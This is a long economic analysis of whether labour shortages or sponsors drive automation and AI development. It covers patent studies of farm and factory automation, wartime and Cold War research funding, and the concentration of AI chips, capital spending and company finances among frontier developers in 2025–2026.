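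In all these cases, people adopted a known technique, which had sometimes taken a long time to become usable. Mechanical cotton picking was technically feasible in the 1920s but became practical for many farmers only two decades later, once they had suitable plant varieties, weedkillers and cotton gins. Scarce labour led tomato growers to buy a harvesting machine, but growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers had no comparable machine in 1964. In the states that lost the most braceros, production of these five crops fell relative to other states and stayed down.

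San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, examines whether the shortage also led people to invent. He searched American patents on harvesting and mowing for the names of 16 crops, then compared the crops by the foreign share of their seasonal labour in 1964, which ranged from 2 per cent for tobacco to 55 per cent for lettuce. For each extra percentage point of foreign labour, the number of patents rose by 3.3 per cent after the programme ended. When he divided the crops at the median, patents for the more exposed half rose by 152 per cent relative to the rest, or by 83 per cent when he weighted each patent by its citations in later patents.

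The percentages are large partly because the average crop had only about four such patents a year before 1965. But the result holds up under several checks. Patents for the least exposed crops hardly changed, so the gap did not come from inventors abandoning those crops. San also predicted each crop's reliance on braceros from its distance from Mexico and the Mexican share of the local population in 1940, which gave a slightly larger effect.

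The effect reached its full size within three or four years, and San infers that some of the inventions were almost ready when the shortage began. It then lasted at least 15 years, which suggests most of the inventions were new. They were variants, though, and the effect was strongest for tasks that had used the most labour.

Patents measure attempts to solve a problem, not whether the resulting machines worked in the field. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign labour in San's sample, yet Clemens and colleagues report a lasting fall in lettuce production. San also finds that farm values fell more in the counties that had relied most on braceros, at least within participating states, so the new machines did not make up for the loss of cheap workers. This complicates the demand account, because farmers wanted the work done cheaply and had much less reason to pay for automation as long as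 braceros could do it.

### Ageing, wages and immigration

Scarce labour has had similar effects on factories. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, because younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work. Countries where the ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points added 1.6 more industrial robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014, compared with an average increase of three. Because migration might respond to technology, they also repeated the estimate using ageing predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, long before most of the robots arrived, and found a slightly larger effect.

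Acemoglu and Restrepo examine the invention of robots as well as their adoption. On their measure, Germany's workforce is ageing faster than the American one by about 20 percentage points. They estimate that a difference of this size raises robotics patents by 24 per cent relative to all other patents. This result is less certain than the one on adoption. When they also controlled for the size of each country's manufacturing sector and its total patenting, the estimate fell by more than a third, and in the full sample of 69 countries it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It held up better among the 31 countries in the sample that belong to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich.

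They found no such increase in patents for computers, nanotechnology or pharmaceuticals. This is mixed evidence for the demand account. It supports the idea that firms invent substitutes for scarce workers, since an ageing workforce makes factory workers scarcer but not clerks. But AI came from computing, and a shortage of factory workers does not seem to have led to more invention there.

Wages provide a more direct test. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) separate automation patents from other machinery patents and estimate how inventing firms respond to wages in their customers' countries. The firms sell to different mixes of countries, 41 in all, so a wage rise in one country affects some firms more than others. A 1 per cent rise in low-skill wages produces 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents but has no such effect on other machinery patents.

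Labour policy can also reduce the incentive to automate. *Induced Automation* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that automation patenting fell after Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s, which loosened the labour market and cut benefits for the long-term unemployed.

In another German case, the supply of workers grew. During the 1990s and 2000s, government policy determined where certain immigrants would live, so they could not move to the regions with the most promising industries. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, compared regions that received more or fewer of these immigrants and found that an increase in low-skilled workers reduced automation patents. The reduction was greatest among large manufacturers and mostly concerned production processes. The 2020 working paper of the same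 title estimated 0.05 fewer patents for each additional worker per thousand manual and unskilled workers, with the largest drop two years after the immigrants arrived.

The four studies of invention use different shocks in different decades, and all find that scarcer or more expensive labour leads to more automation patents. This is good evidence that labour costs influence the direction of technology. It is weaker evidence that they influence the overall rate of invention, because none of the studies measures whether the economy as a whole invented more. Some of the engineers who designed lettuce harvesters might otherwise have designed something unrelated to farming. The patents also don't represent new fields, since San counted only inventions in the existing category of harvesting and mowing, and the other studies likewise counted only machines that fit existing patent categories.

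### Wartime research and the space race

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories. In 1941 it created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which hired universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and other wartime problems. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat estimate that federal investment in research rose to between ten and a hundred times its previous level. They also find that inventors in places that had done more wartime research on a technology patented more in that technology after the war, and that the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies that the office had funded.

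These clusters continued after the office, their first sponsor, closed in 1947. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to the advantages of having inventors and firms close together. But military spending on research remained high during the Cold War and often went to the same places, so the clusters' survival does not show that they could have lasted without any sponsor.

The wartime office also probably opened few new fields. British engineers had working radar before the war, and Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. The office paid for a huge, rapid increase in scale without needing to know what anyone would buy in peacetime.

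The space race, which Drago cites, is a better example of a new field without customers. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested its economic effects in *Moonshot* (2023). NASA's money might have gone to places that were already growing, so comparing places by funding alone would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley used American intelligence reports on Soviet space technology to identify places that had relevant expertise before the race began. Rivalry with the Soviet Union then brought these places research money they would not otherwise have received.

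Manufacturing output, employment and investment grew in the space-related industries of those places. But the effects were about as large as those of other kinds of government spending, which suggests that the research was not unusually effective at raising growth. Kantor and Whalley studied the programme's economic return, and a poor return would not show that the government had failed to advance the technology, since astronauts did reach the Moon.

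The government cut NASA's budget before the Moon landings ended, and nobody walked on the Moon for more than fifty years after 1972. Communications satellites came out of the same burst of spending, but they soon no longer needed a sponsor and kept improving because broadcasters and telephone companies paid to use them. The sponsor account predicts the halt in Moon landings, and the demand account predicts the continued progress of satellites.

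### Strategic Computing and the AI winters

Governments funded AI long before it had many customers. The most ambitious early effort was Strategic Computing, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 1983. Japan had recently launched a state project to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and American officials feared falling behind. DARPA promised the army a vehicle that could drive itself, the air force an automated assistant for pilots and the navy a system to help commanders manage battles.

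Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the programme's cost at about $1 billion over ten years. The programme advanced parallel computing and several parts of AI, but it did not achieve the general machine intelligence it sought, and its managers gradually turned to faster computers. A determined sponsor that feared a rival could not produce that intelligence on schedule, because the researchers lacked methods that would scale and had very little compute by today's standards.

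The programme overlapped with the second of two AI winters, periods when funding collapsed. During the first, in the 1970s, the British government cut support for AI at most universities after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and DARPA reduced its funding for work without a clear military use. Governments had provided nearly all the money. Research revived in the early 1980s when they resumed funding, joined by companies hoping to sell expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

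In the second AI winter, sponsors and customers left at about the same time, so we can't use this episode to tell which mattered more. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become good enough and much cheaper. Many companies also found expert systems expensive to maintain, and DARPA's new head of computing research cut AI funding.

Neither winter is a natural experiment like the end of the Bracero programme, because sponsors cut funding partly in response to disappointing progress in AI. Slow progress after the cuts may have been a continuation of the same problem. There is also no comparison group of AI researchers who kept their funding for unrelated reasons.

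Some of the work that later mattered most continued during the second AI winter. At AT&T's Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models, to read handwritten digits. Banks later used such networks to process cheques. A large company with a customer in mind was paying for research on a method that most of the field had neglected, and the test case was a dull clerical task.

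### Where the pattern breaks down

The proposed pattern fits most of these cases. Labour shortages changed which machines farmers used and which variants inventors worked on, while governments paid for Moon landings and early AI. But several cases do not fit.

The tomato harvester spread when the braceros left, but researchers at the University of California at Davis had developed it, together with a tomato tough enough for it to pick, before the labour shortage came. A public university was therefore the early sponsor of a machine built solely to save labour. The demand for cheap farm work explains the machine's spread better than its origin, though the researchers presumably chose the problem because they expected growers to need the machine.

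The industrial robot is an exception of the opposite kind, because it opened a new field for the sake of replacing labour. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger's company, Unimation, used private money to develop the first one and installed it at a General Motors factory in 1961. But Unimation made no profit until the 1970s, so its backers had to fund it for years in anticipation of demand.

San cites an older example, the economic historian Robert Allen's argument that high wages were a main reason the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. If Allen is right, this example is more important than one from a single field, because labour costs helped to start the age of machines. However, other historians dispute whether British wages were so high.

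A government can also act as a sponsor by creating demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research by Amy Finkelstein showing that public policies to increase vaccination enlarged the market for vaccines, which led companies to run more clinical trials of new ones.

AI development sometimes depends on demand that has nothing to do with labour. In 2012 a neural network trained on two of Nvidia's graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and turned much of the field towards such networks. Nvidia had built the chips for video games, and neither employers seeking cheaper work nor sponsors seeking AGI had paid for most of their development.

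The evidence for the pattern is also skewed by which cases get studied. Economists who study labour costs need a technology that existed before and after a shock to those costs, so their methods would probably miss a new field that high wages had created. Studies of sponsors tend to concentrate on large, famous programmes, and few examine the many small grants that led nowhere. The safest conclusion is that when a technology is far from working, somebody has to fund it without much revenue, such as a state, a university or a company with profits to spare, and that once it nearly works, labour costs can affect it within a few years.

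### What carries over to AI

Frontier models can now do at least part of many office tasks, so the quick response to labour shortages in the Bracero case is more relevant to AI than it would have been in 1990. A shortage of workers should speed up adoption where AI is nearly good enough, and attract inventors to the remaining problems. If AI is still far from able to do the work, employers may do less of it, as the lettuce growers did.

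Acemoglu and Restrepo also provide some historical support for anticipated demand. Expected ageing between 2015 and 2025 had about the same effect on robot adoption before 2015 as ageing that had already happened. So firms invest in automation ahead of labour shortages they can foresee. However, demographers can count future workers decades ahead because those workers have already been born. Investors in AI have no equally reliable way to predict when a model will be able to replace an accountant, or what an employer will pay for it.

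The comparison with harvesters is weakest for general-purpose models. A tomato harvester is no use for lettuce, so San could link a shortage of workers in one crop to patents for that crop. A single frontier model can write code, summarise contracts and answer customers, and its developer pools the money from all these uses. A shortage of paralegals may therefore have little effect on how the developer trains the model, even if the combined wages of all office workers have a large one. Economists also lack a good comparison group, because workers in almost every office job get access to the improved model at the same time.

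Products built on top of the models are more like harvesters. A firm that adapts a model to settle insurance claims creates a variant for one kind of work, and it has good reason to choose work where labour is expensive. So we should expect wages to influence these products more clearly than they influence the training of the underlying models.

Responding to demand for automation also costs more in AI than it did in farming. San counted 800 separate owners of the harvesting patents from the 21 years after the programme ended, with an average of 1.7 patents each. In 1948, individual inventors rather than companies or institutions had owned more than 60 per cent of such patents. A mechanic with a workshop who heard that a farmer couldn't find pickers could try to solve the problem without anyone's permission and without much money. An individual can't respond to the price of office work by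 training a frontier model, because only a few organisations can raise the capital. Even if demand for automation is just as strong as it was on the farms, the beliefs and strategies of those organisations can therefore influence the result more.

These studies also mostly concern low-skilled or manual workers, whereas language models are best at computer work, some of it very well paid. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a press release on the patent study by Hémous and colleagues, reports that they called for research on how rising high-skill wages affect newer automation such as AI. It is reasonable to infer from the existing evidence that programmers' high wages attract investment in coding models, but establishing this would require that research.

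If findings about earlier technologies extend to AI, they also raise a difficulty for the demand account. San's results and the German immigration study both support the prediction that automation weakens its own incentive by making labour more plentiful, and San applies this prediction to AI. Falling wages would then reduce demand for automated work, but they would give a sponsor that wanted AGI for its own sake no reason to slow down.

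## Who funds and owns the inputs to frontier AI

Universities and governments once supplied much of the computing power and expertise for AI research. Companies now supply most of it, and five of them own about 70 per cent of the world's AI chips.

### From universities to companies

Until the early 2000s, universities and companies did roughly equal amounts of AI research. By 2023, when Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson published their study, about 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates took jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Eastwood reports that companies also built the largest model of the year 96 per cent of the time, and that their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

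The number of research faculty stayed roughly flat after 2006, while industry hiring rose eightfold. Public budgets were also small compared with industry's. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the share of AI supercomputing power owned by companies also rose, from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, though its data cover only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers.

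### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, according to a Financial Times count. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. In October, their plans totalled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The paper puts their spending from July to September at just over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

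| Company | Spending, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Reports differ on whether Microsoft cut its spending plan. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that the plan is unchanged, while Fitzgerald reports a $5 billion cut because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) also reports a cut.

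Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a trillion dollars between them. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers, is the fifth large spender. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) calculates that the five companies' capital expenditure over the first nine months of 2026 equalled 2.3 per cent of US GDP, up from 1.33 per cent in 2025, though they spent some of the money abroad. It also reports that their third-quarter spending rose by 118 per cent to $230 billion, which implies about $106 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's figures imply that four of the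 companies alone spent $114 billion in that earlier quarter. The two counts must define spending differently, perhaps in how they treat leases, so neither growth rate is exact.

Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of AI spending. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only about two thirds of the company's third-quarter capital expenditure, and much of the rest went on things like warehouses. Meta's figure probably leaves out some AI spending, because the company is paying only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the buildings when they are ready.

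Until recently, these companies could pay for construction out of profits from advertising, software and retail, but now only Microsoft can. The four firms' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. LaC News24 reports that the four firms and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months. Several AI companies have also sold new shares.

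A company needs little approval from outsiders to spend its own profits, but it has to keep lenders convinced when it borrows. Outside investors may therefore have more influence over the pace of construction than they did in 2025. Some investors are already impatient. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in a day after reporting its results in October.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, rating each chip by the peak number of simple calculations it can do per second relative to Nvidia's H100. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

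Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in TPUs, chips that it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but closing the gap with the American companies would take millions.

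A few sites hold a noticeable share of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, these three data centres had roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies owned in total.

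Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "ownership" loosely, crediting chips to the technology company even where outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders hold it as collateral.

Peak computing power is also a crude measure of what the chips can do. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on newer Epoch AI estimates, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provided half of the peak computing power but 73 per cent of the capacity for agents. Companies that bought chips recently may therefore have a bigger advantage than their share of H100-equivalents suggests. However, these capacities are calculated, and in a test with a real model, one Blackwell chip achieved only about half of the predicted output.

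### Two measures of concentration

Economists often describe a market by its four-firm share, which is the combined share of the four largest firms. This says nothing about how the four divide it. The Herfindahl index does, because it squares each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Four firms with 15 per cent each contribute 900 to the index. If one has 45 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, the four-firm share is still 60 per cent, but they contribute 2,100.

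Both measures can be estimated for chip ownership. Epoch AI names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners. Google has 25 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Meta, with 2.3 million H100-equivalents, has about 11 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Oracle at 7 to 8 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales in 2025, and Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60 per cent of the world's capacity, so Oracle probably owns about 5 per cent. That leaves 30 per cent for Microsoft and Amazon together, which the table divides equally.

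| Owner | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 15 (assumed) | 225 |
| Amazon | 15 (assumed) | 225 |
| Meta | 11 | 121 |
| Oracle | 5 | 25 |
| Everyone else | 29 | up to about 145 |
| Total | 100 | about 1,220 to 1,370 |

The last range depends on whether the other owners are tiny or nearly as large as Oracle. Splitting Microsoft and Amazon's combined share 20 to 10 instead of equally would add only 50 points to the Herfindahl index. The four largest owners hold about 66 per cent of the total, and the index is close to that of a market with seven or eight equal owners. Google's holding alone accounts for about half of it. Chip ownership is therefore concentrated, but not extremely so, since the index is below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines.

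### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. We therefore need figures on chip use to find out who can train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five developers in December 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents probably operating by then.

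| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The top four used about a third of the world's operating AI compute, or nearly half if new chips take six months to install instead of three. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The Herfindahl index for all AI compute was below 600 if no other user was larger than SpaceXAI. It was about 2,200, well above the American threshold, if the market includes only these five developers.

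The narrower market is more relevant to who can train frontier models, although it leaves out Chinese developers and the in-house laboratories of Microsoft and Amazon. The wider market includes a lot of computing power outside the leading developers. Some of it could presumably help a new developer catch up, if its owners were willing to rent it out.

That reserve may not last. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world total and kept growing a third faster than the rest, they would have 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and chip production would probably limit their growth before then.

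### Chip design, manufacture and cloud computing

A few firms design and make most of the chips used for AI. Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60 per cent of AI computing capacity, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian report on Epoch AI's data. Manufacturing depends on even fewer companies. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, identifies ASML in chipmaking equipment, SK Hynix in memory and TSMC in fabrication as chokepoints.

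A chokepoint can give a government a place to intervene, but controlling one does not make a company a sponsor of AI development. TSMC makes chips for whoever orders them, so its buyers drive its growth. About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue has come from its four or five largest customers, but in the quarter that ended in January 2026, sales to its other customers grew faster.

Cloud computing is similarly concentrated. Amazon has 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026), but specialised newcomers such as CoreWeave and Nebius are among the fastest-growing suppliers. The largest companies' share of chips rose until the end of 2025, but the newcomers' growth is an early sign that it may not keep rising.

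### Private investment

Companies worldwide invested more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026 up to November, according to Stanford University data that ABC Color cites. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of the year. If Stanford's total includes both amounts, the two developers received about a fifth of it. Their share of venture capital alone must be higher, because corporate investment also includes takeovers.

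Inflation-adjusted investment in American start-ups outside AI has stagnated. Funding for the leading AI developers also has limits. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest round but raised $11 billion.

Some backers are states. MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and its Stargate data-centre project. Such a fund might want a financial return, influence over the technology, or both, and we cannot tell which from the size of its stake.

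### Rivals and open-weight models

A few large owners can still compete hard with one another. At the end of 2025, at least five developers had enough chips to train frontier models, and the uncertainty ranges for the top two overlap too much for outsiders to tell which had more. Meta (2026) announced in October that it had launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. OpenAI long had the most paying customers among businesses that use the payments company Ramp, but Anthropic caught up in the first half of 2026.

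In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall the claim in a leaked 2023 Google memo that AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them. They argue that this keeps developers in an endless race to be seen as the leader, much like the Red Queen effect.

Chinese laboratories are further evidence that owning most of the machines does not stop others from building advanced AI. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap depends on the task. When British and American government testers had Kimi K3 carry out a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

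A lag of four months makes a permanent monopoly look unlikely, but the followers might advance more slowly without the leaders. Followers can learn which methods work from the leaders' products and publications, and some may train on the output of the leaders' models. If the leading American developers stopped, the others could probably match today's frontier before long, but to go beyond it they would have to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. Since Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the chips, a developer elsewhere that wanted to take the lead would probably have to rent computing power from American firms.

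### What owners do with their machines

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out many of their AI chips, and about half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business. A company that rents out chips expands because customers are paying or because it expects them to. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. This only partly fits the demand account, because some of the largest customers are AI developers who pay part of the rent with investors' money.

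Meta has no cloud business. In mid-2025 it used roughly half its chips for frontier AI and half to rank posts and advertisements, which already makes money. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the company is working towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta has also told investors that its AI app Muse, now very expensive to run, will become highly profitable as efficiency improves. Either the pursuit of superintelligence or the expected profit from Muse would justify buying the same chips.

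Google also has a defensive motive for investing in AI. It added more AI to its search engine as chatbots became popular, and The Business Times reports that this has made search less profitable. Ownership figures don't distinguish this motive from the hope of selling automated work, but Google might keep spending to protect search even if AI revenue fell.

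## Company accounts: money from customers and money from investors

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business, so their accounts show fairly directly how much of the cost of frontier development their customers cover. In 2025, revenue covered less than 40 per cent of operating costs at both companies. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its costs and OpenAI's covered about half.

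### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is a private company, but *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) reported figures from its audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified.

| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running models for users) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
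| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In 2025 OpenAI spent $14.8 billion on serving users, selling and administration, $1.7 billion more than its revenue, so investors paid for all of its research and development. Even if we treat marketing as an investment in future customers, current customers paid for only about a fifth of the research.

The accounts, as Zitron reports them, do not list compute separately, but OpenAI paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power, including $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.0 billion for cost of revenue. If those payments approximate its spending on compute, OpenAI earned about $0.76 for each dollar it spent on compute and used about three fifths of that spending for research. Both figures are rough. OpenAI also rented computing power from other companies, which would lower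 the true ratio, but the payments to Microsoft may include a contractual share of OpenAI's revenue, which would raise it.

OpenAI's position has improved since then. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue covered about 48 per cent of costs, up from about 40 per cent in the second quarter. The comparison with 2025 may overstate the improvement, because the quarterly losses match the "adjusted" margins OpenAI gave investors, and adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as share-based pay.

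Reports of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue conflict. In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that it was close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. But according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report on the company's results, OpenAI told investors that month that the figure was about $50 billion.

The quarterly revenue fits the lower figure much better. A run rate of $70 billion is $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI had earned that in September, it would have earned only $4.2 billion in July and August combined, slightly less per month than in the spring. But its president, Greg Brockman, credits products launched in early July with a strong recovery, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

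Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the gap to accounting. This is plausible because a developer can count sales through cloud companies either in full or after subtracting the cloud company's share. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections.

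### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. A week later it added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes them in detail. Unlike OpenAI's accounts, the prospectus gives a total for compute and infrastructure, so we can calculate revenue per dollar of compute for each period.

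| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | $0.50 | −2.1 |
| All of 2025 | 4.59 | 7.3 | $0.63 | worse than −8 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | about 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | about 5.6 | $2.08 | +1.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 | $1.82 | −0.7 |
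| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 | −0.6 |

Payments from customers began to cover Anthropic's compute bill in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter they covered all its operating costs, including salaries and marketing, but in the third they fell slightly short. Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter without about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

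The ratio in any one quarter depends heavily on past forecasts. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill in the spring of 2026 reflected what it had expected in early 2025. Demand turned out much higher, which raised revenue but hardly affected the bill. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, renting extra capacity at short notice and at a much higher price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

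In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on training, research and its own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the accounts that these uses took at least $5.9 billion, or 66 per cent, compared with $2.4 billion for paying customers and at most $0.6 billion for free access to Claude. A year earlier, the share for these uses was at least about half.

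Anthropic states in the prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available. It could presumably have sold more by moving some compute from research to customers, but it kept two thirds of its compute for other purposes. Its managers therefore gave up some revenue in 2026 to build better models later. A company might do this because it expects those models to earn much more, because it fears that rivals will make its current ones obsolete, or because its leaders value progress for its own sake.

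### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was $0.7 billion. Most of the difference was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic had issued the notes to raise money, and accounting rules require it to keep revaluing them.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares that are now worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, that right is worth about $3 billion, and the company records a loss of $2 billion. The company pays no cash as a result, so it still has the same amount of money for chips and researchers. Existing shareholders bear a cost, because the lender can get shares at the old price.

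The charge has therefore grown with Anthropic's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The rest of the half-year loss, about $7.6 billion, came from other items outside Anthropic's operations.

OpenAI recorded a similar charge of $41.6 billion in 2025, when it converted to a for-profit company. Its operating loss that year was $20.9 billion, so Jacobs is far too low in suggesting, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, that its underlying loss was closer to $8 billion. Operating results are the better guide to whether customers cover costs at either company.

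### Do customers now pay for progress?

Customers' money first has to cover the service they receive, so comparing revenue with total costs doesn't quite show how much customers pay for progress. The table therefore subtracts the costs of serving and selling from revenue to find what remains for research and administration. This subtraction also makes the two companies more comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue and records their cut as a selling cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

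| $ billions | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Serving customers | 7.50 | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Selling, including partners' fees | 5.73 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Left for research and administration | −0.16 | 0.02 | 10.7 |
| Research and administration | 20.75 | about 2.2 | about 11.4 |
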